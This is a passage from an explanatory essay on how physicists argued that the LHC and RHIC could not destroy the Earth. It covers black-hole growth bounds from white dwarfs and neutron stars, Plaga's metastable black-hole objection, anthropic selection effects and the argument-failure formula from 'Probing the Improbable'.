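A trapped black hole would start out thousands of times smaller than a proton and fall back and forth through the planet. It could capture an atomic nucleus only if the nucleus passed close enough for the black hole's pull to overcome the forces holding the nucleus in place. Once the black hole could pull in matter from distances larger than an atom, the surrounding material would flow into it like a fluid, and the speed of sound in the material would limit how fast it grew.

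Giddings and Mangano chose assumptions that make this growth as fast as possible. For example, they assumed that the black hole absorbs every nucleus it captures and that solid rock resists no more than a liquid would.

The result depends mostly on the size of the extra dimensions. A black hole grows quickly only while it captures matter over distances short enough for gravity to be stronger than usual. If gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV, two extra dimensions of equal size (six in all, counting time) would each be about half a millimetre across, three would each be about 4 nanometres, and four or more would each be smaller than an atom. A single extra dimension can also make gravity strong at this energy if it is strongly curved, or "warped".

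| Dimensions of space and time | Fastest growth inside the Earth | Slowest destruction of a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5, in the most dangerous warped case | Hundreds of thousands of years | Decades (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | About a thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | More than 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

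With eight or more dimensions, the Sun would burn out long before the black hole did any harm. After 100 billion years, the black hole would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes and take in energy at about 300 kilowatts. With seven dimensions, that rate would reach about 10 gigawatts after billions of years, compared with the 40,000 gigawatts of heat that already flow out of the Earth's interior.

How quickly a black hole could consume the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this is less than about 20 nanometres, slow growth alone keeps the Earth safe for billions of years. If it is much larger, as with six dimensions or some warped versions of five, the calculation allows a black hole to consume the Earth in a time that is long for people but short for a planet. Giddings and Mangano turned to dead stars to rule out these cases.

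### What white dwarfs add

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth. Its centre can have a density of 10 tonnes per cubic centimetre. A black hole at the same stage of growth would grow roughly 19,000 times faster there than inside the Earth. If cosmic rays can make dangerous black holes and some white dwarfs can stop them, none of those white dwarfs should survive to old age. As with the exploding stars, their destruction would not have killed us, so we could notice that they were missing.

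Giddings and Mangano calculated how much matter a black hole would have to cross before it stopped. The heaviest one the LHC could make in six dimensions would have to cross 6.5×10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre. A line through the centre of a white dwarf with the Sun's mass crosses 13×10¹⁵, and a line through one 20 per cent heavier crosses 38×10¹⁵, so these stars have about two and six times the necessary matter. This margin is modest, like the factor of 1.6 in the 1946 ignition report, and both come from pessimistic inputs. For example, Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole slows only by swallowing particles, and ignored the momentum it would lose by deflecting others.

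Only stars more than about 1.1 times as heavy as the Sun would stop the heaviest black holes in seven dimensions, but this matters less because those black holes would take more than 20 billion years to threaten the Earth.

The argument also needs enough cosmic rays of sufficient energy to reach the star. Giddings and Mangano examined three ways in which they might not:

- **Composition.** An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each of them collides much less violently than a single proton with the same total energy. The measurements suggested a mixture of light and heavy nuclei. Giddings and Mangano also calculated the result for cosmic rays made entirely of iron, which contradicted the data.
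- **Energy.** The team measuring the rays might have overestimated their energies. An error of 20 per cent would roughly halve the number of black holes in the all-iron case.
- **Magnetic fields.** A strong field makes charged particles lose energy before they hit the star. The argument therefore needs white dwarfs with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss, which is weak for this kind of star.

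In the all-iron case, they expected a suitable white dwarf to trap more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years. Even with the most pessimistic assumption about how much of the collision energy goes into the black hole, they expected more than 100 in 50 million years. One would be enough to destroy the star. The Moon could have survived by luck at the level of risk that the RHIC bounds allowed. But if a star is expected to trap 100 black holes, its chance of trapping none is about 4×10⁻⁴⁴. Luck can't explain its survival, so the remaining doubt is about the theory used to calculate the expected number.

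Giddings and Mangano listed eight white dwarfs with weak enough magnetic fields and estimated ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. The oldest seemed to have 1.17 times the Sun's mass, although another method gave a lower figure and astronomers were still checking. The argument doesn't depend on any one star, since several others on the list are heavy and old enough.

### Neutron stars as a further check

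Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs and would stop a black hole within a fraction of a millimetre. But even their weakest known magnetic fields are hundreds of times stronger than the limit for white dwarfs and would drain most of the energy from incoming cosmic rays.

Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit a companion star. Cosmic rays can hit the companion and make black holes there. Magnetic fields don't deflect neutral black holes, so some would fly straight into the neutron star. Over a billion years, a neutron star in such a pair gets the equivalent of about 2 million years of full exposure to cosmic rays. If there were eight dimensions and only 10 per cent of cosmic rays were protons, about ten of the heaviest black holes would reach the neutron star in that time.

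This check would be weaker if heavy nuclei made up a larger share of cosmic rays. High-energy neutrinos would produce thousands of black holes per million years whatever the mix of nuclei, but in 2008 nobody had measured neutrinos at the necessary energies, and Giddings and Mangano didn't treat that calculation as certain.

Evidence from neutron stars is most useful if there are eight or more dimensions, but in that case the Earth would already be safe for 100 billion years. The six-dimensional case matters more, and there neutron stars provide a second check because they would stop black holes that somehow passed through a white dwarf.

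### How the 2008 review differed from the 2003 one

The main addition in CERN's 2008 review was the argument that black holes would be harmless even if they didn't evaporate. It came from work by Giddings and Mangano, and Mangano also co-wrote the review. Ellis and colleagues wrote that physicists had considered the difference in speed between the products of cosmic-ray and collider collisions in detail only after the 2003 report.

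| Feared event | Argument in 2003 | What the 2008 review added |
|---|---|---|
| Black holes | They evaporate almost at once | Charged ones would stop in the Earth or Sun; neutral ones would grow too slowly or would have destroyed dense stars |
| Strangelets | Known ways of making them are too weak | Eight years of RHIC data |
| Magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole | One would destroy only about a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth | The Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, and it still exists |
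| Vacuum decay | Cosmic rays would already have caused it | The same argument, with updated counts of natural collisions |

The RHIC data also bear on two of Kent's doubts about the lunar bounds, the use of iron in place of gold and the assumed strangelet speeds. RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same model described the particles from both copper and gold collisions. Their speeds also covered a range at least as broad as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed for strangelets. These results support the lunar argument, but they concern ordinary particles and can't show directly how a strangelet would behave.

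RHIC's results also fitted a model in which particles come out of a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making a strangelet in these collisions to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. At the LHC, the furnace would be at least as hot and the protons and neutrons more thinly spread, so strangelets should be rarer still. This is a better reason to think the LHC was safe than the cosmic-ray count, which Dar and colleagues had found to be weak at LHC energies, but it depends on the theory of how strangelets form.

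The 2008 review considered black holes that evaporate almost immediately and ones that are stable, but it said little about any that might last for an intermediate time.

### Plaga's objection about metastable black holes

Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, argued in August 2008 that black holes could still pose a risk if they were metastable, surviving long enough to absorb matter before they evaporated. He accepted the technical conclusions of Giddings and Mangano for the black holes they had considered. His argument used a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which small black holes would be metastable because they radiate much less than Hawking predicted, with the radiation increasing as they grow.

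In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. By then its radiation is strong enough to hold back the surrounding matter, and it stops growing because it releases energy as fast as it takes in mass. Its power is about 5×10¹⁶ watts, which equals 12 megatons of TNT every second, or about 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth. Such a black hole near the surface would have the effect of hydrogen bombs exploding continuously at CERN, and one deeper down would eventually overheat the planet.

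A white dwarf could contain the same kind of black hole without showing any sign of it. Plaga calculated that the black hole would give off more power there, but still about 10,000 times less than the star already loses as it cools. It would take more than ten billion times the star's present age to consume the star. If so, the survival of old white dwarfs would not be evidence that the collider was safe, because the danger to the Earth would come from the heat the black hole gave off.

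In a reply the same month, *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued that Plaga's figure for the radiated power was too high by a factor of 10²³. His black hole is about 10⁻⁷ metres in radius, and the usual formula gives an object of that size a power of only about 0.1 microwatts. His scenario is supposed to suppress Hawking radiation, but his figure is far higher than Hawking predicted. They traced the difference to a formula that expresses the power in terms of the black hole's mass. That formula applies only when mass and radius are related as in ordinary four-dimensional gravity, and in that case a black hole of the mass Plaga considered would be at least 10¹⁵ times smaller.

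In a revised version of his paper, Plaga replied that he had followed Casadio and Harms, who set the scale of their formula in the same way, and that the usual formula does not apply in their model. This explains where his number came from, but not why a black hole of that size should shine as brightly as one many powers of ten smaller, so Giddings and Mangano seem to have the stronger argument. If the radiation is negligible, nothing stops the black hole from growing, and it would destroy white dwarfs after all.

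Casadio and Harms, with a colleague, argued in 2009 that black holes would not grow catastrophically in their own model. Plaga replied that this holds only if a mass that the theory does not fix is below about 10,000 kilograms. He calculated that the mass would be higher if the extra dimension were curved over more than about 15 micrometres, and experiments had only excluded lengths above 44 micrometres. He was right that this left a range of possible values, but his argument for danger still depended on the disputed power, because a black hole that simply kept growing would also destroy white dwarfs.

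Plaga also made a simpler objection, which Giddings and Mangano did not address in their reply. They had assumed that every black hole has at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because the standard theory is reliable only above that mass. Lighter black holes might exist, and nobody knows how they would interact with matter. If they interacted less than expected, they might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Plaga noted that in six dimensions, reducing the interaction by less than a factor of ten would be enough.

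The argument from old stars has a gap. Stopping a fast black hole depends on what happens very close to it, while its later growth in the Earth depends mostly on its longer-range pull, so an error about stopping would not necessarily make the black hole harmless. The gap looks narrow, because a fast black hole could roughly double its mass by absorbing a single particle, and a few such collisions would bring it into the range that the theory describes. Neutron stars would also still stop it if its interactions were only ten times weaker.

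Plaga proposed that CERN raise the LHC's energy in steps of about a factor of two during start-up, look for signs of danger after each step, and stop the machine if the detectors recorded anything like a metastable black hole. CERN had planned to start at more than five times the energy of any previous collider, and later reduced this to 3.5 times because of technical problems. Plaga's precautions could not have helped if the first dangerous black hole did its damage within milliseconds, but they would have limited the number of collisions at each new energy before anyone looked at the results.

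### What searches at the LHC have found

No search at the LHC has found a microscopic black hole. A black hole that evaporated as Hawking predicted would leave a burst of many energetic particles. In 2018 the team running CMS, one of the two largest detectors, reported no excess of such bursts in collisions at 13 TeV. This result ruled out black holes lighter than about 10 TeV in some theories with extra dimensions.

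These limits have little bearing on the feared case. A stable, neutral black hole would leave the detector without emitting a burst of particles, so someone who doubts Hawking radiation can't rely on a search for the particles it would produce.

Other searches don't depend on black holes evaporating. If extra dimensions exist, some collisions should send energy into them, and the detector would record a jet of particles with nothing visible to balance it. In 2021 the team running ATLAS, the other large detector, reported no excess of these events. This implies that gravity becomes strong only above about 11 TeV with two extra dimensions and above about 6 TeV with six. On Giddings and Mangano's assumption that a black hole has at least three times that mass, the lightest would weigh about 33 TeV or 18 TeV, both beyond the LHC's reach.

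This strengthens the case for safety with six dimensions, where the argument that the Earth was safe depended on white dwarfs. The ATLAS limits don't directly cover the warped five-dimensional case, and they don't rule out the lighter black holes that Plaga raised for many extra dimensions.

### What several layers add to one

*Probing the Improbable* calls Giddings and Mangano's work a good example of bounding a risk with several sub-arguments, and points out that they never gave a probability of disaster. For a disaster to happen, black holes would have to form at the LHC, survive without evaporating, lose their charge and grow quickly, and the argument from stars would have to be wrong.

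How much each argument adds depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. If a single mistake would undermine all of them, that chance could be as high as one in a thousand.

Some of the layers in the LHC case do share assumptions, but this does not always make them weaker:

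- **Evaporation and loss of charge** rest on similar quantum principles. If physicists are wrong about those principles near a black hole, it would probably keep its charge as well as its mass. It would then stop in the Earth or Sun, whose survival shows that such black holes are harmless. The shared assumption makes the dangerous combination less likely.
- **Growth in the Earth and in white dwarfs** comes from the same equations. If they overestimate both rates by the same factor, white dwarfs still die about 19,000 times faster than the Earth. With six dimensions, growth could be 1,000 times slower than calculated and a white dwarf would still last only about a million years.
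- **White dwarfs and neutron stars** both depend on the measured cosmic rays. An error in the composition or energy of the rays would weaken both. Neutron stars are useful mainly because they stop black holes so easily, which is where the margin for white dwarfs is smallest.
- **All the arguments from stars** assume that a black hole dangerous to the Earth would also destroy a dense star. Plaga's metastable black hole would defeat all of them at once, and this makes his objection important even if his figure for the power is wrong.

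The evidence from stars and the theory of evaporation are the most nearly independent arguments for the LHC's safety. If physicists learned that Hawking was wrong about evaporation, they wouldn't have to reopen the question of whether the LHC is safe, because white dwarfs would still have existed for a billion years. The 1999 dismissal of black holes relied only on the weakness of gravity, and new theories were enough to undermine that argument for the LHC.

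The LHC safety argument would not automatically cover a larger collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider. They ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge and considered additional ways neutral ones might form in nature. Giddings and Mangano's formulas show why their older analysis would not be enough. An iron nucleus would need about 3×10²⁰ electronvolts to match a 100 TeV collision between protons, more than the highest energy in the data they used. Assuming that all cosmic rays are iron left a comfortable margin for the LHC, but at 100 TeV it would yield none of the heaviest black holes. In the warped five-dimensional case, stopping a 100 TeV black hole could also take about seven times more matter than Giddings and Mangano's heaviest white dwarf contains along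 its diameter.

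## What Earth's survival can and cannot prove

Astronomers could notice a missing white dwarf, but no one would be left to notice if a black hole had destroyed the Earth. The question is how much this selection effect weakens the Earth's long survival as evidence.

### Planets that look back

Suppose that 1,600 planets each face a 50 per cent chance of destruction every billion years, and that another 1,600 face no danger. After four billion years, the dangerous group has halved four times, to about 100 planets. Scientists on those 100 planets study their rocks and find four billion years without a fatal catastrophe. Scientists on the safe planets find the same, so neither group can tell from its record which kind of planet it lives on.

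However, 1,700 planets have survived, and only 100 of them are dangerous. A scientist who knew these numbers should put the chance of living on a dangerous planet at about 6 per cent, even though half of all the planets were dangerous at the start. The estimate falls because the scientist's planet still exists, and the record adds nothing to that. Most of the dispute about the Earth's survival is over whether we may count our planet's continued existence as evidence.

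The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that Earth's survival does not show that cosmic catastrophes are rare. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), they wrote that our being alive does not even seem to rule out that vacuum decay typically sterilises a cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky so far.

### Evidence that does not depend on our being here

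One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left people alive. If any other planet in the solar system had turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, it would still pull on its neighbours, and astronomers would detect its mass without seeing a planet. But Tegmark and Bostrom noted that a collapsing planet might throw out black holes or strangelets that destroyed the Earth as well, leaving no one to observe it. They therefore also considered planets around other stars, which astronomers have seen pass in front of their stars at full size. Stars more than ten billion years old are even better evidence, because a star would capture such particles more easily than a planet would.

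The same test sorts the evidence that physicists used for the colliders.

| Evidence | Would we be here if the disaster had happened? | Does the selection effect weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's own survival | No | Yes |
| No vacuum decay in our part of the universe | No | Yes |
| The Moon's survival | Perhaps not | Partly |
| The rate of exploding stars in other galaxies | Yes | No |
| Old white dwarfs and neutron stars | Yes | No |

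The Moon's survival is doubtful evidence because turning the Moon into strange matter would release a great deal of energy. If a millionth of its mass quickly became heat and light, the share reaching Earth would be more than enough to boil the oceans. Unless the change was very slow, people might never have lived to see the result.

The test does not work for vacuum decay, because it spreads at nearly the speed of light. We would see the destruction of a distant region only at about the moment it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that a slower chain reaction would show up as dark spheres in the sky, but they needed a different argument for vacuum decay.

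### Why the Earth's late formation matters

The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. Suppose that catastrophes sterilise any given region of space at a steady rate, on average once every τ billion years. The chance that a region stays unharmed for t billion years is then

e^(−t/τ)

Observers can arise only where no catastrophe has occurred since the Big Bang, either before their planet formed or while life evolved on it. If τ is 1 billion years, a region is about 60 times less likely to be intact 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang than 5 billion years after it. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, and few on planets that formed as late as ours.

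Tegmark and Bostrom started with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each stage of cosmic history, based on simulations of how heavy elements built up and how often stellar explosions sterilised planets. They multiplied this estimate by the survival formula to calculate what share of observers would find themselves on a planet that formed as late as the Earth or later. That share falls below 5 per cent if τ is under 2.5 billion years, below 1 per cent if τ is under 1.6 billion, and below 0.1 per cent if τ is under 1.1 billion. They concluded, at 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

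Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but the calculation doesn't depend on it. Any given length of time reduces the chance of survival by the same factor on a planet that formed early as on one that formed late, so the factor cancels when the two are compared.

The result depends on a simulated history of planet formation and on the assumption that catastrophes happen at a steady rate. Tegmark and Bostrom thought the simulation's assumptions could change the result by about 20 per cent. A colleague, Jordi Miralda-Escudé, pointed out that the limit should be stricter for vacuum decay. As the universe ages, vacuum decay could reach us from an ever larger region, so the chance of escaping it should fall faster than the steady-rate formula implies.

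For colliders, they combined this limit with the RHIC review's statement that, if a disaster of this kind is possible, natural collisions should trigger it at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. A limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years therefore implies a limit of one accelerator catastrophe per trillion years, or an annual risk of at most 10⁻¹².

This is far weaker than the bound of 2×10⁻³⁶ on vacuum decay over RHIC's whole run, but most of the difference comes from the cautious factor of 1,000. A rate of one decay per 1.1 billion years would mean about 12 expected decays in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, while the original bound allowed only one. Using 12 raises the bound only to about 2.5×10⁻³⁵. Tegmark and Bostrom identified a real bias in the reasoning about vacuum decay, but correcting for it hardly changed the conclusion.

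Their argument assumes that natural collisions are comparable to the collider's, so it does not resolve the doubts about gold nuclei and slow debris at RHIC.

It also covers only dangers that don't depend on human activity. The paper's list includes a hostile robot race that colonises space, because such a race could arrive from elsewhere whatever people did. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology, such as nuclear war and engineered microbes, and they say this still leaves plenty to worry about.

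### The anthropic shadow

The astronomer Milan Ćirković extended the worry from colliders to natural disasters in general. He used a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), then developed it with Sandberg and Bostrom in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They called the effect an anthropic shadow because our records cannot include catastrophes that we could not have survived.

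Their example concerns giant volcanic eruptions. Suppose that an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in each million years, and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Imagine 1,100 planets like ours:

- On 550 planets there is no eruption, and everyone survives.
- On the other 550 there is an eruption, and people survive on 55 of them.
- Of the 605 planets with survivors, 55 have an eruption in their past, which is one in 11.

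The true chance is one in two, so an estimate based on the survivors' records is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving the eruption approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They thought this undermines only estimates for hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors, that are still poorly understood, and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth. For example, nobody could ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because the impact would have wiped out our ancestors. By contrast, we can estimate the chance of a black hole passing through the solar system from what astronomers know about our part of the galaxy, with little reliance on Earth's history.

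On colliders, they criticised Hut and Rees's 1983 argument from the survival of the Earth and the Moon, and found the same error in CERN's 2008 review, which had appealed to the age of the solar system. The criticism is fair for vacuum decay. It is weaker against the review's case on black holes, because other stars like the Sun would also stop the electrically charged ones, and we can see that those stars have survived. For neutral black holes, the review already relied on evidence from dead stars.

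### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He accepts that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce, but says that survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that the two effects cancel.

The eruption example shows how. Suppose we know of 22 periods, with eruptions in two of them. That matches the survivors' rate of one in 11, so the shadow argument suggests a true chance of one in two. Compare the two hypotheses directly:

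- If the chance per period is 1/11, the probability of that exact history is (1/11)² × (10/11)²⁰, or about 0.0012.
- If the chance is 1/2, it is (1/2)²², or about 0.00000024.

We also have to include the chance of surviving both eruptions, but that is one in a hundred on either hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The record favours 1/11 by a factor of about 5,000. The 5.5 is correct as the number of eruptions survivors would expect to find if they already knew the true rate, but here we are trying to infer that rate.

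Thomas defends this with a story about two people who study the same history. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth cannot hurt her. Jill could have discovered that the Earth was dead, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence of safety. Jack has the same information about the Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why Jack's estimate should differ because he knows he is Jack.

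Similarly, a skydiver could never look back on a fatal parachute failure, but a hundred safe jumps are still a good reason to trust her parachute.

Earth's survival is harder to interpret when the danger comes from a law of nature and so is the same everywhere. Suppose that all 1,600 planets in a universe are dangerous, leaving 100 with observers, or that all are safe, leaving 1,600. Either way, some observers will find that their planet has survived. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two principles that people use in such cases, and they give different answers here.

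- The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses that make one's own existence more likely. The safe universe offers 16 times as many planets on which to exist, so the odds are 16 to 1 in its favour.
- The self-sampling assumption tells a person to reason as if someone had picked her at random from a population of observers. If that population is everyone on surviving planets of the same age, she was certain to find a clean record in either universe, and the odds stay even.

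On this second approach, the result depends on the population she chooses. Brewer and colleagues combine the two principles and argue that the choice does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the population is large enough for the question. The shadow argument needs a population made up only of survivors at our own stage of history, and there seems to be little reason to prefer one that narrow.

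Thomas avoids choosing between the principles by holding that people should normally match their credences to the known chances, which he acknowledges is contentious. The shadow still has defenders. *A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper about runaway global warming, argues that three replies to it fail, including the one based on self-indication.

For colliders, it makes little difference which side is right. When Thomas reworked the calculation by Tegmark and Bostrom using only the absence of vacuum decay since the Big Bang, the lower limit on τ at 95 per cent confidence rose from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. That is less than a factor of two, whereas the assumptions about iron and gold had changed the RHIC bounds by many powers of ten.

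### "They went ahead and nothing happened"

The physicists said that the bomb, RHIC and the LHC were safe, all three went ahead, and the world is still here. People also conclude from this that the physicists seem to have known how to assess such risks.

Bayes' rule shows how much this adds. It says that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the evidence:

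new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the assessments were careful ÷ chance of the evidence if they were careless)

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the three assessments were careful. Suppose also that a careful assessor clears only projects with practically no risk, so three good outcomes are certain. A careless assessor clears projects because of a bad argument, but most projects would not end the world even if nobody checked them. *Probing the Improbable* uses one in 1,000 as an illustrative chance of catastrophe when the argument for safety is unsound. At that rate, three careless assessments would still be followed by three good outcomes 99.7 per cent of the time.

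| Chance that a carelessly cleared project ends in catastrophe | Chance of three good outcomes anyway | Confidence that the assessments were careful, starting at 50% | Good outcomes needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 50.1% | 2,943 |
| 1 in 10 | 72.9% | 57.8% | 28 |
| 1 in 2 | 12.5% | 88.9% | 5 |

Three safe outcomes are strong evidence that the physicists were careful only to someone who thinks careless physicists would have destroyed the world about half the time. Trinity's safe outcome may be no evidence at all, because if Bethe was right that igniting the air is physically impossible, the test would have ended safely even if the calculations had been wrong.

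The table's figures also depend on Thomas's view that survival counts as evidence. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would say that survivors were bound to see three good outcomes, and would stay at 50 per cent. In the top row, the two views differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

People can better judge an assessment by checking its reasoning and inputs, which they can do whether or not anything went wrong. Later measurements of nitrogen fusion tested the 1946 calculation this way, and Kent found the flaw in the first RHIC review by working through its argument.

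## How often safety arguments turn out to be wrong

Kent found that flaw using only the reviewers' own numbers. Other flaws are harder to see, and anyone who relies on a safety report has to allow for undiscovered ones. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a way to do this. Its main claim is that when the estimated probability of a catastrophe is tiny, the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong matters more than the estimate itself.

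### Two ways for a catastrophe to happen

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the report's argument is sound. The writers assumed their argument was sound, so their figure is P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The reader wants to know P(X), the probability of X whether or not the argument is sound.

The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

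P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives the argument-failure formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000. Among a million projects with reports like this, about 1,000 would have flawed reports, and we would expect one catastrophe among those 1,000. We would expect only 0.001 catastrophes among the other 999,000. The total risk is just over one in a million per project, about 1,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion.

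Claiming that a catastrophe is impossible sets P(X|A), its probability if the safety argument is sound, to zero. It doesn't change the second term, the probability that the argument is wrong and the catastrophe happens. Bethe made this kind of claim when he said ignition was "simply impossible", and so did CERN when it said there was no basis for any conceivable threat.

In general, doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it, so nearly any other value will be higher. The formula changes large estimates little. For example, it might raise a 10 per cent risk to 10.001 per cent. It also matters little when the stakes are low, since few people would worry about an extra one in a million chance of a house fire.

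Using pessimistic inputs, as the 1946 ignition report did, protects against wrong numbers but not against leaving a reaction out of the calculation.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation, each of which can fail separately. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. She then builds a model from the asteroid's measured position, speed and mass, deciding whether to include the pull of the other planets. Finally, she does the calculation. The theory only has to be adequate for the purpose, not strictly true. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many problems about planets but not for electrons in atoms.

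If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The model depends on the theory, so the probability that the model is adequate is conditional on the theory being adequate (T). Whether the calculation is correct doesn't depend on either, because someone can do the sums correctly for a bad model. Suppose the theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, the model a 1 in 100 chance and the calculation a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The argument then has about a 1.2 per cent chance of failing, mostly because of the model.

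| Part | A failure elsewhere in science | How it came up with the bomb and the colliders |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody knew that radioactivity heats it | The 1999 dismissal of black holes assumed that gravity stays weak at short distances |
| Model | The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb left out a reaction | CERN's 2003 study had not examined in detail how fast the products of cosmic-ray collisions move |
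| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric | A physicist asked Hamming to check the arithmetic of the ignition problem, and nothing else |

Modeling is especially open to expectation bias, the tendency to arrive at the answer one hopes for, because it involves so many choices. Ord and colleagues note that this applies to protesters hoping to find danger as well as to advocates hoping to find safety.

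The mistake Kent found in the first RHIC review doesn't fit neatly into any of the three parts. The theory, the model and the calculations could all have been right, and the reviewers would still have been wrong to call the result a comfortable margin. This is the easiest kind of mistake for outsiders to catch, because they can judge whether the number supports that conclusion without knowing any nuclear physics.

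### How often scientists make mistakes

Nobody has counted the errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrowed error rates from other fields.

The rate at which journals retract, or withdraw, published articles gives some evidence of how often research is seriously flawed. A study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, found that journals had retracted about six articles in every 100,000. Its statistical model implied a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the most prestigious ones. Another study attributed 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 to honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on serious flaws, since journals retract only articles whose faults are large and noticeable. They add that error rates may be lower in the hard sciences than in applied ones.

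Errors in simple arithmetic are also common when lives depend on the answer. In a typical hospital study, about 5 per cent of the drug doses that staff give involve a mistake, and 15 to 40 per cent of those mistakes are in the size of the dose, so roughly one or two doses in every hundred are the wrong size. People who assess risks have more time to check their work than nurses do, and Ord and colleagues suggest a one in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation.

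Calculations done by computer also contain errors. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in about 88 per cent of them. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* applies some of these rates to the LHC and suggests a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment is wrong. The one in 10 comes from a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Johnson describes it as the share of articles with flawed statistics, but Ord and colleagues report it as the share of individual results with errors, about 11 per cent, and attribute most of the errors to rounding and copying. An article usually contains many results, so the share of articles with at least one error may well be higher, though a rounding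 error rarely overturns a conclusion.

Mistakes are worryingly common, but most do not harm the argument. Ord and colleagues, for example, call the lost Mars Climate Orbiter the "Mars Climate Observer", which does not affect their argument. The formula needs the rate of errors large enough to change the conclusion, and none of the borrowed rates measures that.

The collider arguments themselves are a better sample, though a very small one. At least three of those that physicists published needed repair:

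- Hut and Rees overlooked the selection effect in their 1983 argument about vacuum decay.
- The first RHIC review misjudged its own safety margin. New theories of gravity also overtook its dismissal of black holes within two years, as far as the LHC was concerned.
- CERN's 2003 study relied on black holes evaporating, and its 2008 review added a case that didn't.

This rate is closer to one in two than to one in 1,000. However, the repaired arguments all reached the same conclusion as the originals. For example, correcting for the selection effect hardly changed the bound on vacuum decay. Ord and colleagues call the failure to account for that effect a significant flaw and stress that RHIC ran for five years before anyone noticed it. This is fair evidence that experts find mistakes slowly, but weaker evidence that finding a mistake reveals a danger.

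The collider record suggests that experts often make mistakes in safety arguments but seldom reach the wrong conclusion. The evidence is not conclusive, because the physicists who repaired the arguments mostly expected to find that the colliders were safe.

### What happens to a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰

The smallest number in the LHC debate came from a talk Mangano gave at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Johnson writes that physicists had published no odds of a black-hole disaster, but that Mangano "spoke of probabilities of less than 10⁻⁴⁰". A reader would naturally take this to be the chance that the LHC destroys the Earth.

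Johnson's footnote explains that Mangano was talking about the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. The arithmetic is the same as in the argument from old stars. If cosmic rays should have left about 92 black holes in a star on average, the chance that they left none is e⁻⁹², or about 10⁻⁴⁰. Mangano added that there are several such stars.

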